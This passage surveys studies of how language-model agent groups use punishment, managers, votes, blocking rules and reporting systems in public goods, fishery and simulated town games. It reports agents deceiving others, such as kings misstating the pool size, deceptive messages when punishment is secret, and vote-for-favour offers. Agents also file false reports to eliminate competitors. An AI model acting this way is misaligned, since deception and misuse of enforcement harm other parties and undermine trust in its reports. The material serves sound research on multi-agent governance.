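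A player who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, because 0.4 comes back from the pot. In groups using the 7-billion-parameter model, each contributed token also drew about half a punishment point, which removed another 1.6 tokens, so agents in these groups had good reason to contribute less.

The 32-billion-parameter model punished low contributors instead. For each extra token an agent contributed, it received a quarter of a punishment point less. That saved it 0.75 tokens, slightly more than the 0.6 tokens the contribution cost, so even a selfish player should have contributed more, but contributions didn't rise.

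The prompts may explain this. The contribution prompts that Teo prints don't mention punishment, and their record of earlier rounds contains only contributions and earnings. If agents saw these prompts in the punishment games, they had no warning that they could be punished for giving little. After being punished, they could at most notice that they had earned less than expected.

Teo also tested whether the sanction's name mattered, keeping the payoffs the same but calling it "punishment points", "deduction points", "fees" or just "points" in the prompt. No name consistently raised contributions, and Teo attributes their decline to the sanction's economic cost rather than its wording.

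That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because changing the sanction's name often affected contributions more than adding the sanction did. The 14-billion-parameter model's final contribution was 5.9 tokens when the sanction was called "points" and 10.7 when it was called "punishment". That gap is more than twice the drop shown in the table, where the sanction was called "deduction". The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 8.0 tokens with "punishment", the same as without any sanction. Across the four models in this test, contributions were lower with the sanction than without it in 15 of 16 combinations of model and name. Punishment clearly didn't produce the large gain seen in humans, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

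### Heavier punishers and their declining groups

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026), a larger comparison with human data, found a similar result. It tested twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, using a game with the same payoffs and price of punishment as Teo's.

The effect of punishment on final-round contributions could be tested in nine models. Contributions fell significantly in four of them, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Across eleven models, those that spent more on punishment had larger declines (rank correlation −0.84). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

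Median spending on punishment was 2.5 points per agent per round. Each point spent removes three from the target, so the group loses a total of 10 points per agent. Full contribution would add only 12 points per agent. A group that punishes this heavily every round can lose most of what it could gain from cooperation, even if all its members contribute.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents know how to use punishment, but that groups of them respond to it in the opposite way from people. The correlation could have other explanations. If agents punish generous players, as some of the Qwen 2.5 models did, contributing less is a reasonable response. The study reports how much agents spent on punishment but not whom they punished. Causation could also run the other way, because a group whose contributions are collapsing for some other reason has more defectors to punish.

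The effect of punishment also depends on how much the models give without it. When punishment isn't available, people in the human benchmark give about 15% of their endowment in the last round, so punishment can raise contributions a lot. Four of the eleven models already gave at least 97%, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions but could easily lower them. Qwen3-8B's agents gave everything in both the first and last rounds, so they probably had nobody to punish.

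### Targeting, response or both

The clearest problem with the three Qwen 2.5 models that punished generosity is poor targeting. The 32-billion-parameter model targeted its punishment sensibly, but the agents did not respond to it, perhaps only because they had no warning. Bin Tareaf's models may have punished the wrong agents, failed to respond to punishment, or both.

A test with scripted punishers could separate these explanations. The prompt would announce the penalty, and a program would always punish the lowest contributor. If the agents then give more, they respond properly to punishment, and peer punishment fails because they target it poorly. If they still give less, better targeting won't help. The Avalon-M1 training experiment showed that models can at least learn to cooperate in games with sanctions.

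An agent's instructions can also weaken the threat of punishment. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) describes a similar four-player game in which agents could pay to punish. When the prompt told them to maximise their final earnings, contributions stayed near zero. This fits the earlier backward induction argument that purely selfish agents never pay to punish, so the option doesn't deter anyone.

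Other agents may punish the enforcer. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which agents countered second-order free riding by punishing players who failed to punish defectors. However, when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished cheats. Horiguchi and colleagues suggest that the other agents saw such punishment as a disruption of order.

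### A gain with almost no punishment

The most encouraging result comes from a different game, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). In each random pair, one agent, the donor, could give up some of its resources, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met again, but donors could see what the recipient had given its previous partner and a little of what earlier partners had done.

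Twelve copies of a model played twelve rounds without knowing how many there would be. The six richest agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. In a second version, donors could also spend x units to take 2x from the recipient.

Giving agents the option to punish raised average resources for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, greatly reduced them for Gemini 1.5 Flash and barely changed them for GPT-4o. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65% and Claude's in 0.06%. Each model played up to 7,200 encounters over five runs, so Claude's agents punished at most about four times.

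So few penalties can't have done much to discipline defectors directly. The threat of punishment may have helped, because the prompt reminded agents that others might punish them too. That would fit the idea that punishment must be announced to deter. Donors could already sanction a stingy recipient without spending anything, by refusing to donate.

Chance is another plausible explanation for Claude's improvement. Without the option to punish, two of Claude's five runs failed to develop cooperation. Those two started with average donations of 44% and 47%, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. If small differences at the start decide whether cooperation develops, a slightly different prompt or a lucky first generation could produce the improvement. Vallinder and Hughes also found large variation between Claude's runs with punishment. Gemini's loss is easier to explain, since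 every unit its agents spent on punishment destroyed three.

### When agents write the rules themselves

Agents may also differ in whether they want peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six GPT-OSS-120B agents propose rules and vote on them every ten rounds. Other groups had to follow a rulebook that an automated search had found in advance. One of the three environments was a public goods game with 10 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.5, where a punishment again cost 1 token and removed 3.

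In 30 runs, ten of them in the public goods game, the voting agents never proposed that players pay to punish each other. The search did produce such a rule, in a rulebook that told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. Groups with this rulebook scored 0.472 for stability in the public goods game, out of a maximum of about 0.6, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules.

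Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. Yet one of the rules they quote from the voting groups is a 5% penalty for contributing too little. These agents seem to have objected less to penalties than to paying for them personally. They had good reason, since the game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, and an agent that spent its tokens on punishment while others saved theirs risked being eliminated next.

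The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of punishment either. The rulebook also required everyone to contribute the maximum, which could have produced the gain without any penalty.

Punishment helps to stabilise whatever norm a group enforces, even after that norm has become harmful. In a further test, the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so that every contribution destroyed value. Groups still under the old rulebook continued to contribute and punish. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that could write new rules and 0.513 for groups with no rules.

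### Talking a defector round

People often confront a defector in conversation before they impose a penalty, and agents can try this too. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2024 that tested such skills. Teams submitted 25 agents, which all ran on Gemma 2 9B but differed in the code around it. The agents faced unfamiliar partners in text-based situations, such as a strike that succeeds only if enough workers join.

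Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills it seemed to require. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a scenario required discouraging antisocial behaviour. The same was true of several other skills, including persuasion and negotiation. The lowest-scoring agents were typically weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, while skill at persuasion separated the best agents from a simple baseline.

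Skill at discouraging antisocial behaviour is hard to separate from skill at persuasion, because both types of situation that involved the first also involved the second. The contest also used only 14 held-out scenarios and one small model. Some teams reported that their agents did much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the code didn't transfer well to new situations.

These agents also didn't have to buy punishment at a fixed price, so their low scores are weak evidence about their willingness to pay. The scores suggest instead that the agents are bad at talking defectors into changing course. Persuading a partner that understands the rules and still gains by breaking them is harder than correcting a miscalculation, which is mostly what the GovSim conversation about overfishing seems to have required.

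## Sanctions imposed by a leader, a vote or a rule

Under peer punishment, each player can leave the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding. A group can largely prevent this by giving enforcement to an institution, such as an elected manager, a binding vote or a rule that a program applies automatically. A manager who alone can punish cannot leave the task to anyone else, and when a program collects the fines, nobody has to give up tokens to impose them. If a rule takes effect only after somebody reports an offence, however, players can still leave the reporting to others.

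A manager who controls every sanction can spare its allies, take more than its share or do nothing. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate societies of agents as governed systems. It lists costly enforcement, punishment cascades and failures of repair among the problems to expect.

### Fines, restitution, exclusion and blocking

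A fine takes tokens or other property from an offender after the act. Restitution puts what the offender took back into the common stock. Exclusion removes the offender from the group. Blocking stops a forbidden act before it takes effect.

The GovSim lake shows why the choice between a leader, a vote and a rule matters. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles. Suppose four fishers take 10 tons each and a fifth takes 40, leaving 20 tons in the lake.

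| Response | Stock at the start of the next month |
|---|---|
| A fine, or nothing | 40 |
| Exclusion of the fifth fisher | 40 |
| Return of the 40 tons after regrowth | 80 |
| Return of the 40 tons before regrowth | 100 |
| Blocking any catch above 10 tons | 100 |

A fine or an exclusion can improve only later months. After an exclusion, the four remaining fishers can take only 5 tons each without shrinking the stock further. Returning fish late helps only if the lake survives until then, and if the fifth fisher takes all 60 remaining tons, the game ends before anyone can return them.

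### Returning the catch

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests restitution in a similar fishing game. A single greedy outsider emptied the fishery within two to three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. When a majority vote could immediately return the sanctioned agent's catch to the pool, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models, with eight random seeds (p < 0.015). Expelling the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

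Restitution works the first time a group uses it, whatever the outsider thinks of it, but a penalty deters the outsider only if the outsider notices it, connects it with the catch and cares enough to change. An agent instructed to grab as much as possible may never do all three.

Restitution can also deter, but only if it is very likely. In the lake example, an outsider who takes 40 tons and loses them all with probability p keeps 40(1 − p) on average. That is less than an honest catch of 10 only if p is above three quarters. The lake still benefits every time the vote passes, even if the outsider never learns.

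Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it. The paper concludes that formal enforcement works because it doesn't rely on agents responding to each other socially. But it still needs a majority to vote for it, and agents may be more selective about which sanctions they support than the result suggests. In Rehm's fishery, they almost never voted to expel a named member. Returning fish is milder, so it may be easier to pass. *Learning from regulatory failure*, by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, offers a human parallel, arguing that Ostrom's principle of restorative justice helps inexperienced groups create wiser enforcement systems.

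### A manager who can punish

Seyedin and colleagues put one agent, the manager, in charge of all sanctions. Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Only the manager sees what each agent contributed. Each round, it can spend up to 10 tokens from its own earnings on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowers or raises the target's earnings by 3.

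As with peer punishment, a manager who spends tokens on punishment can earn them back. Spending five tokens to punish a worker takes away more than the 13.6 tokens that the worker gains by contributing nothing, and the manager gets back 6.4 tokens in every later round in which that worker contributes in full. The budget is only large enough to punish two complete free riders this heavily at once. But a manager can deter all four workers by threatening to spend the whole budget on whoever contributes least, as long as each worker expects the others to contribute.

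Copies of the six models behaved as follows when they had no manager and no communication. The models date from June 2026 or earlier, and cooperation again means any contribution above zero.

| Model | Cooperation rate | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 9.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 8.44 |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.52 |
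| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 |

With a manager, Grok's cooperation rate rose to 100% and Qwen's to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose the manager. Agents in these groups could also talk to each other, and communication alone had already raised Grok's rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. The manager therefore added about 5 points for Grok and no clear gain for Qwen, although the paper credits enforcement with getting these defectors to cooperate. The figures are also noisy. When the researchers reran the condition with neither a manager nor communication, Gemini cooperated in 55.5% of cases instead of 96%.

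Groups of mixed models are better evidence, because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, every mix of five models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in each mix that included Qwen and barely changed in the mix that didn't. When Qwen and Grok were both present, they drifted towards contributing nothing by round 20. But four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager.

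The manager's model seems to matter a good deal, although Seyedin and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on the workers' model and not on the manager's. Qwen workers cooperated in 91% to 95% of cases under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o managers, well above the rate in all-Qwen groups. Claude and Grok workers cooperated fully under every manager tested, but Claude workers gave only 10 tokens each under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

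The ranking of managers by group earnings is also hard to interpret, because rewards raise the group's total even if nobody's behaviour changes. A reward costs the manager 1 token and gives the recipient 3, so a manager who spends the full reward budget adds 20 tokens. GPT-4o, which rarely used either budget, ranked fifth of six. Its low rank may reflect weak enforcement, or only the rewards it didn't give.

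### Pay, secrecy and elections

A salary gives agents a reason to want the manager's job. When the manager earned 5 extra tokens a round, Qwen's private offers of favours for votes rose from 12 to 26 per 100 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round), and Claude's rose from 20 to 24. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, which had made no such offers before, made between 1 and 7. GPT-4o made none with or without the salary. Agents kept only 18% of the deals the researchers could trace. Claude's groups remained among the highest earners, so vote-trading didn't obviously ruin its enforcement.

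The researchers also varied who found out about a punishment. Normally, everyone saw who had lost tokens and why. Under the most secretive rule, the target saw only that some tokens were missing. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok always did what they had said they would when punishment was public. When it was secret, 2.0% of Claude's messages, 2.4% of GPT-4o's and 4.3% of Grok's were deceptive. DeepSeek's rate stayed at zero, and Qwen's stayed above 21%. The researchers present the increases as honest models starting to cheat, but with five trials per condition, changes of 2 to 4 points could easily be noise.

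Elections every five rounds were meant to keep the manager accountable. Incumbents won all 27 elections in groups made up of a single model and 44 of 48 in mixed groups. Challengers split the opposition vote, and incumbents could vote for themselves. The mixed groups were already cooperating almost perfectly, so their voters had little reason to replace the manager, and the incumbents' wins there are weak evidence of entrenched power. Researchers would need to install a bad manager to test whether elections restrain one.

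### Quotas without penalties

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It adapts the GovSim fishery to run for six months with eight agents and random regrowth of the fish. Each month, four candidates each publish an agenda with fishing quotas and an enforcement approach, and the other four agents vote. The prompts give the candidates different characters, from altruistic to competitive.

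Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than leaderless groups and lasted 128.6% longer. With GPT-4o and instructions to be honest, these were the average survival times:

| Leadership | Months survived out of 6 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| Elected | 4.5 |
| Permanent leader who values everyone's catch | 5.8 |
| Permanent competitive leader | 1.1 |

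A good permanent leader did better than elected ones, but elections protected groups from the worst candidates. Competitive candidates often received no votes.

The leaders promised fines, reduced quotas and suspensions in their agendas, but the game never carried these out, so actual penalties can't explain the gain. A more likely cause is the public quota announced before anyone fishes, since agents in the original GovSim also did much better once the prompt included a number. The candidates' characters may also have helped, because half the agents in the election groups had assigned characters, some of them altruistic, while the leaderless groups had only neutral agents.

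Electing a leader also didn't help GPT-4.1 groups when the prompt allowed agents to mislead each other. Groups with elected leaders lasted 3.3 months, and leaderless groups lasted 3.4.

### A ruler who can take whatever is left

A leader with real power may be more dangerous than one who only publishes quotas. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* tests this in a simulation called SovSim, where four agents share a pool of $120. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves.

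In the boss game, one agent moves last, after seeing the others' choices, but can take no more than $30, like everyone else. In the king game, the last mover can take everything that remains. A further version lets the king tell the others a false pool size before they choose. These are average survival times over five runs:

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
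| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The cap on how much the boss could take made groups last much longer, an average of 8.2 rounds compared with 4.5 under a king. The program makes it impossible for the boss to exceed the cap, so this is evidence for blocking excessive taking rather than punishing it, although the paper compares the cap to Ostrom's graduated sanctions.

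Most kings also earned less than they could have. Suppose the other three agents take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes all of it earns 28 and ends the game. A king who takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, and earns 8 + 15 = 23. If the others keep taking $12, the king can repeat this for eleven rounds and empty the pool in the twelfth, for a total of 281. GPT-4o's king came fairly close to this plan, so its restraint is weak evidence of goodwill. It took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, and wrote that sustainability no longer mattered in the final month.

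The other models apparently understood the sustainable strategy better than their play showed. When asked separate questions, all six chose it over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. In tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no real difference, so the models weren't just acting out a familiar role.

In the human experiment behind SovSim, 19 kings took $18.16 on average. They played only one round, so a selfish king would have taken everything. The language models played twelve rounds. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 and Llama's took $60 in the first round, when restraint was still profitable.

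The subordinates' reactions contributed to the damage. GPT-5's subordinates exceeded their fair share of the sustainable catch in 8% of moves under a boss and 64% under a king, and some reasoned that cooperation was futile if the king could take the rest. Kings who could misreport the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. An honest king's power already shortened survival, and the ability to misreport didn't shorten it significantly further.

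SovSim shows that limits on the powerful agent's actions are more reliable than that agent's judgement. The king cannot punish, so the game doesn't test whether a strong enforcer would protect the pool from other agents.

### A town where rules had little behind them

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used a much less structured setting. Its agents lived in a simulated town for 15 days and had more than 120 tools, which let them work, talk, propose laws and attack each other. A proposal could sanction a named agent, and it passed if 70% of the agents voting at the town hall approved it. With all ten agents present, four could block any sanction.

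The town had a constitution and a police station, but a crime report had no effect and no crime led to punishment, as Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) explain in *Guardrails Between Agents*. The results differed enormously between models:

| Model in the town | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Stable government by discussion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All ten agents alive, but extreme violence and property destruction |
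| Grok 4.1 Fast | Extreme violence, all ten agents dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | Little violence, but all ten agents dead |
| Mixed | Three agents alive |

Each town ran only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Survival is also a poor measure of order. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tentatively conclude from the logs that the agents died because they ran out of energy, not because others killed them.

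### Punishing crimes or making them impossible

In November 2026, Hyland-Wood and colleagues published a test of what happens when the town enforces its rules. They built a smaller version of the town with ten agents, all running on Grok 4.20, and four crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. They designed the enforcement system themselves, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported every run.

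Under one set of rules, the program blocked any attempt to commit a crime. Under two others, a victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. One of these relied on witnesses, who often failed to prove the crime, and the other on a signed record of every action, which always identified a real crime. Each row gives totals for five runs. The first four rows come from three-day runs in which agents could report only at the police station, and the last two from two-day runs in which they could report from anywhere.

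| Rule | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Sanctions, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Sanctions, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sanctions, witnesses, reports from anywhere | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Sanctions, signed record, reports from anywhere | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

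Anchor was an agent with instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one game hour. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it had been instructed to create.

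This is strong evidence that a sanction can fail against an agent whose instructions favour the offence. It is weaker evidence about deterrence in general, because the average penalty was smaller than the gain from offending. An intimidation gained the offender 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even with certain proof, the expected penalty was about 69 points. With witness evidence, it was about 34. Under the condition pF ≥ g, deterrence would have required sanctions for at least 38% of intimidations.

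The certainty of proof may have deterred the other nine agents. They committed 2.6 crimes per game day without enforcement, and 0.6 and 1.1 in the two sets of runs with the signed record. Witness evidence had no consistent effect (1.2 and 2.8 crimes per game day). But the prompt for the signed-record runs also stated that a reported crime "is always proven", so that statement may have mattered as much as the proof.

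Second-order free riding appeared again when agents left crimes unreported. When reporting required a walk to the police station, agents reported 16% of crimes with witness evidence and 4% with the signed record. Reporting also made agents targets. In the three-day runs, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents who had reported them, and in the two-day runs they committed 32.

Blocking doesn't require reports, and it necessarily prevented every crime, but Anchor kept trying to commit them. When the program instead allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their intimidations and switched to punching. A blocking rule therefore has to cover every harmful act that agents might substitute. It also doesn't work for acts whose harm depends on their meaning, such as sending a misleading message.

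### When the enforcer is a party to the dispute

An honest program ran all these towns. In a final study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them, which included Anchor, run the platform. When this host was honest, no crimes occurred. When it cheated, it let Anchor commit 71 crimes, deleted them from the log and rejected all 42 complaints. It also upheld 55 false reports against agents of the other organisations. The researchers scripted the cheating, so it isn't evidence that agents would choose to cheat.

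The victims didn't restrain the host. They filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although none had succeeded, and nobody proposed removing any of the host's agents.

A different rule did stop the cheating. Every organisation kept its own copy of the record, and an action took effect only if every organisation except the actor's approved it. Similarly, every organisation except the accused's had to agree to a conviction. In five runs with the same cheats, there were no crimes and no false convictions.

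This protection works only if at least one of the organisations checking each action or accusation is honest. If two of the three colluded, they could convict an innocent agent belonging to the third. Unanimity also gives each organisation a veto, which a dishonest one could use to block its rivals' legitimate actions. The scripted cheats didn't include that tactic.

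## False accusations and other misuse of enforcement

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, July 2026) lets competing language model agents report each other for breaking rules, to test whether they abuse enforcement. Some models filed false reports to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to.

An agent misuses enforcement when it uses a power meant for stopping defectors, such as reporting, punishing or voting to expel, for its own advantage. For example, a fisher who falsely accuses a neighbour to get the neighbour's share of the lake is misusing enforcement, while one who exceeds the cap is only defecting. False sanctions can also result from honest mistakes. Better evidence reduces these mistakes, but an accuser who knows the accusation is false needs a reason not to make it. Both kinds of false sanction can drive out cooperators,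 and the risk of being falsely sanctioned may keep parties from joining a treaty.

Experimenters can't directly observe what an agent believes, so they must infer it from patterns in its behaviour. Some of the Qwen 2.5 models in Teo's public goods game punished generous contributors, but they gained nothing from it, and the behaviour changed with model size and wording. That looks more like confusion than misuse. False accusations that become more common when they benefit the accuser are better evidence of misuse.

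### Competitors who can report each other

Ye and Steinhardt built three environments. In the marketing game, each agent advertises a product on a social network, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite post. In the chatbot game, pairs of agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. In the fishery, adapted from GovSim, agents earn whatever they catch from a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish. The researchers based the environments' written norms on Meta's advertising rules, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries.

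The games last 15 rounds, and half of the agents are compliant. Any agent can report others and give a reason. In the simplest version, one report removes its target, which then earns nothing for the rest of the game. Agents see which competitors are gone but not who reported them.

To create non-compliant agents, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Next-80B on examples of bad advice and insecure code. The examples were unrelated to the games, and the researchers still told these agents in the prompts to follow the norms. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the compliant agents on good advice and secure code, so fine-tuning itself can't explain the differences between the two groups. In other runs, instead of fine-tuning agents to be non-compliant, they used prompts to tell them to win at all costs, hint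 that enforcement could eliminate competitors, or directly tell them to use reports for this.

GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent had broken a norm. A report counted as accurate if GPT-5-mini had flagged the reported agent and as false otherwise.

In the marketing and chatbot games, the fine-tuned non-compliant agents' reports were false much more often than the compliant agents' reports, and enforcement removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. In the fishery, the same non-compliant models filed mostly accurate reports, and enforcement worked much better. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern after the same fine-tuning.

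Some non-compliant marketing agents wrote openly that they would report another agent because its product competed with theirs. In rare cases, agents also threatened competitors or asked others to report a third party. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports, but the number of competitors made no clear difference.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, was too lenient. When the researchers compared it with the stronger GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared in the marketing game, 28% in the chatbot game and 37% in the fishery. Ye and Steinhardt point out that their violation rates are therefore conservative. But this leniency also inflates the number of false reports, since some of the agents counted as falsely accused had probably broken a norm. It is unlikely to explain the gap between compliant and non-compliant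 accusers, because the same judge assessed both groups' reports.

### When self-interest makes an honest monitor

Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference between environments to what an accuser stands to gain. In the marketing game, removing any competitor frees up votes, even if that competitor followed the norms. In the fishery, an agent gains most by removing those who overfish. The fish population regrows by at most 225 per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. A fisher who takes the maximum of 100 uses as many fish as about nine restrained ones, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the overfisher first.

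Suppose an agent gains b when any competitor leaves, gains an extra h if that competitor was damaging something they share, and loses c on average for a false report. It then gains b + h by reporting a violator and b − c by reporting a compliant competitor. A large h makes violators the most attractive targets, but the agent still gains from false reports if c is less than b. In the fishery, b was small but positive, because even a restrained fisher's departure leaves about 11 more fish for the others. In the simplest version of the game, c was zero, so a purely selfish agent would have had reason to report compliant fishers too.

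Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports in the fishery far more often than the fine-tuned agents did, and most agents were gone within three rounds. The same prompt raised false reporting only modestly in the other two games. Sharing a resource is therefore not enough to make every self-interested agent monitor others honestly.

The fine-tuned agents may also have been more accurate in the fishery because agents there see everyone's exact catch, and an excessive catch is easier to recognise than a deceptive advertisement. Chance also affects accuracy. In the transcripts used to check the judge, GPT-5-mini flagged 31% of marketing agents and 55% of fishers, so a report against a random agent would usually be false in the marketing game and slightly more likely to be accurate than false in the fishery. However, it flagged 56% of agents in the chatbot game, where false reports were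 common, so chance can't explain the whole pattern.

The chatbot prompt may also have encouraged agents to use reports to climb the leaderboard, because a single sentence instructed them to think about improving their position and about whether to report their last opponent. But compliant agents were given the same instruction, so it doesn't explain why non-compliant agents made more false accusations.

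A cleaner test would keep the fishery and its visible catches but give each agent a separate stock, so that overfishing harmed only the overfisher. Agents would still need some reward for removing a competitor, or they would have no reason to lie. If the non-compliant agents then reported less accurately, self-interest would most likely explain their earlier honesty.

### Five ways to handle a report

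Ye and Steinhardt compare five mechanisms that all rely on voluntary reports and punish by removal, but differ in how they decide whom to remove.

**Naive** removes every reported agent.

**Checked** sends the report to a small verifier model, Qwen3-0.6B, which examines the target's public actions over the last three rounds and the accuser's stated reason. Checked removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation. False accusers face no penalty and can try again in the next round, and the platform must run a check for every report.

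**Backfire** adds a penalty that removes the accuser from the game if the verifier rejects the report. The penalty is the same for one honest mistake as for systematic lying. If the verifier rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, that agent has a 65% chance of being removed by its tenth report.

**RepVote** gives each agent a reputation that depends on its record as an accuser:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

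Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the verifier upheld, and f is the number it rejected. The constants are α = 2 and β = 1, so every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the accuser's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target only once the score reaches 2/3. The score then returns to zero, and the reputations of all contributing accusers rise or fall with the verdict. A new agent can trigger a check with one report, but an agent with a record of false reports must accuse the same target again or be joined by other accusers.

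A liar can protect its reputation under RepVote by mixing accurate reports with false ones. **EscRepVote** makes this harder with a penalty factor k. The first false report counts k times, the second 2k times, the third 3k times, and so on:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k·f(f + 1)/2)

With the default k = 3, an agent with one valid report and two false ones has a reputation of (2 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50 under RepVote. EscRepVote counts the two false reports as 3 + 6 = 9, so the agent's reputation is 3 / (3 + 1 + 9) = 0.23. Two such agents can together trigger a check under RepVote, but EscRepVote requires three. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs three more valid reports under RepVote and 17 more under EscRepVote.

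The difference grows with time. An agent that files 300 reports and always keeps its reputation at or above 2/3 can include up to 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote. If every false report counted three times, without escalation, the limit would be 42.

But the formula can't distinguish a liar from an honest agent who is sometimes wrong. If the verifier rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports, EscRepVote lowers that agent's reputation below 2/3 after about 107 reports and eventually towards zero. This hardly matters in a 15-round game, but a permanent institution would need to let old mistakes expire. It would also have to stop discredited accusers from rejoining under a new name, since newcomers start with a good reputation.

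### Why no mechanism wins everywhere

The researchers tracked what share of violators and what share of compliant agents each mechanism had removed as the game went on. Their score is the area under the resulting curve divided by the area that random removal would give. A mechanism that always removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents scores 2, and random removal scores 1. These are the averages over eight runs with different random seeds:

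| Game and non-compliant agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, abuse hinted at | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
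| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, abuse hinted at | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, abuse hinted at | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

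Even the tiny verifier helps. Checked scores higher than Naive in 11 settings and ties in the other.

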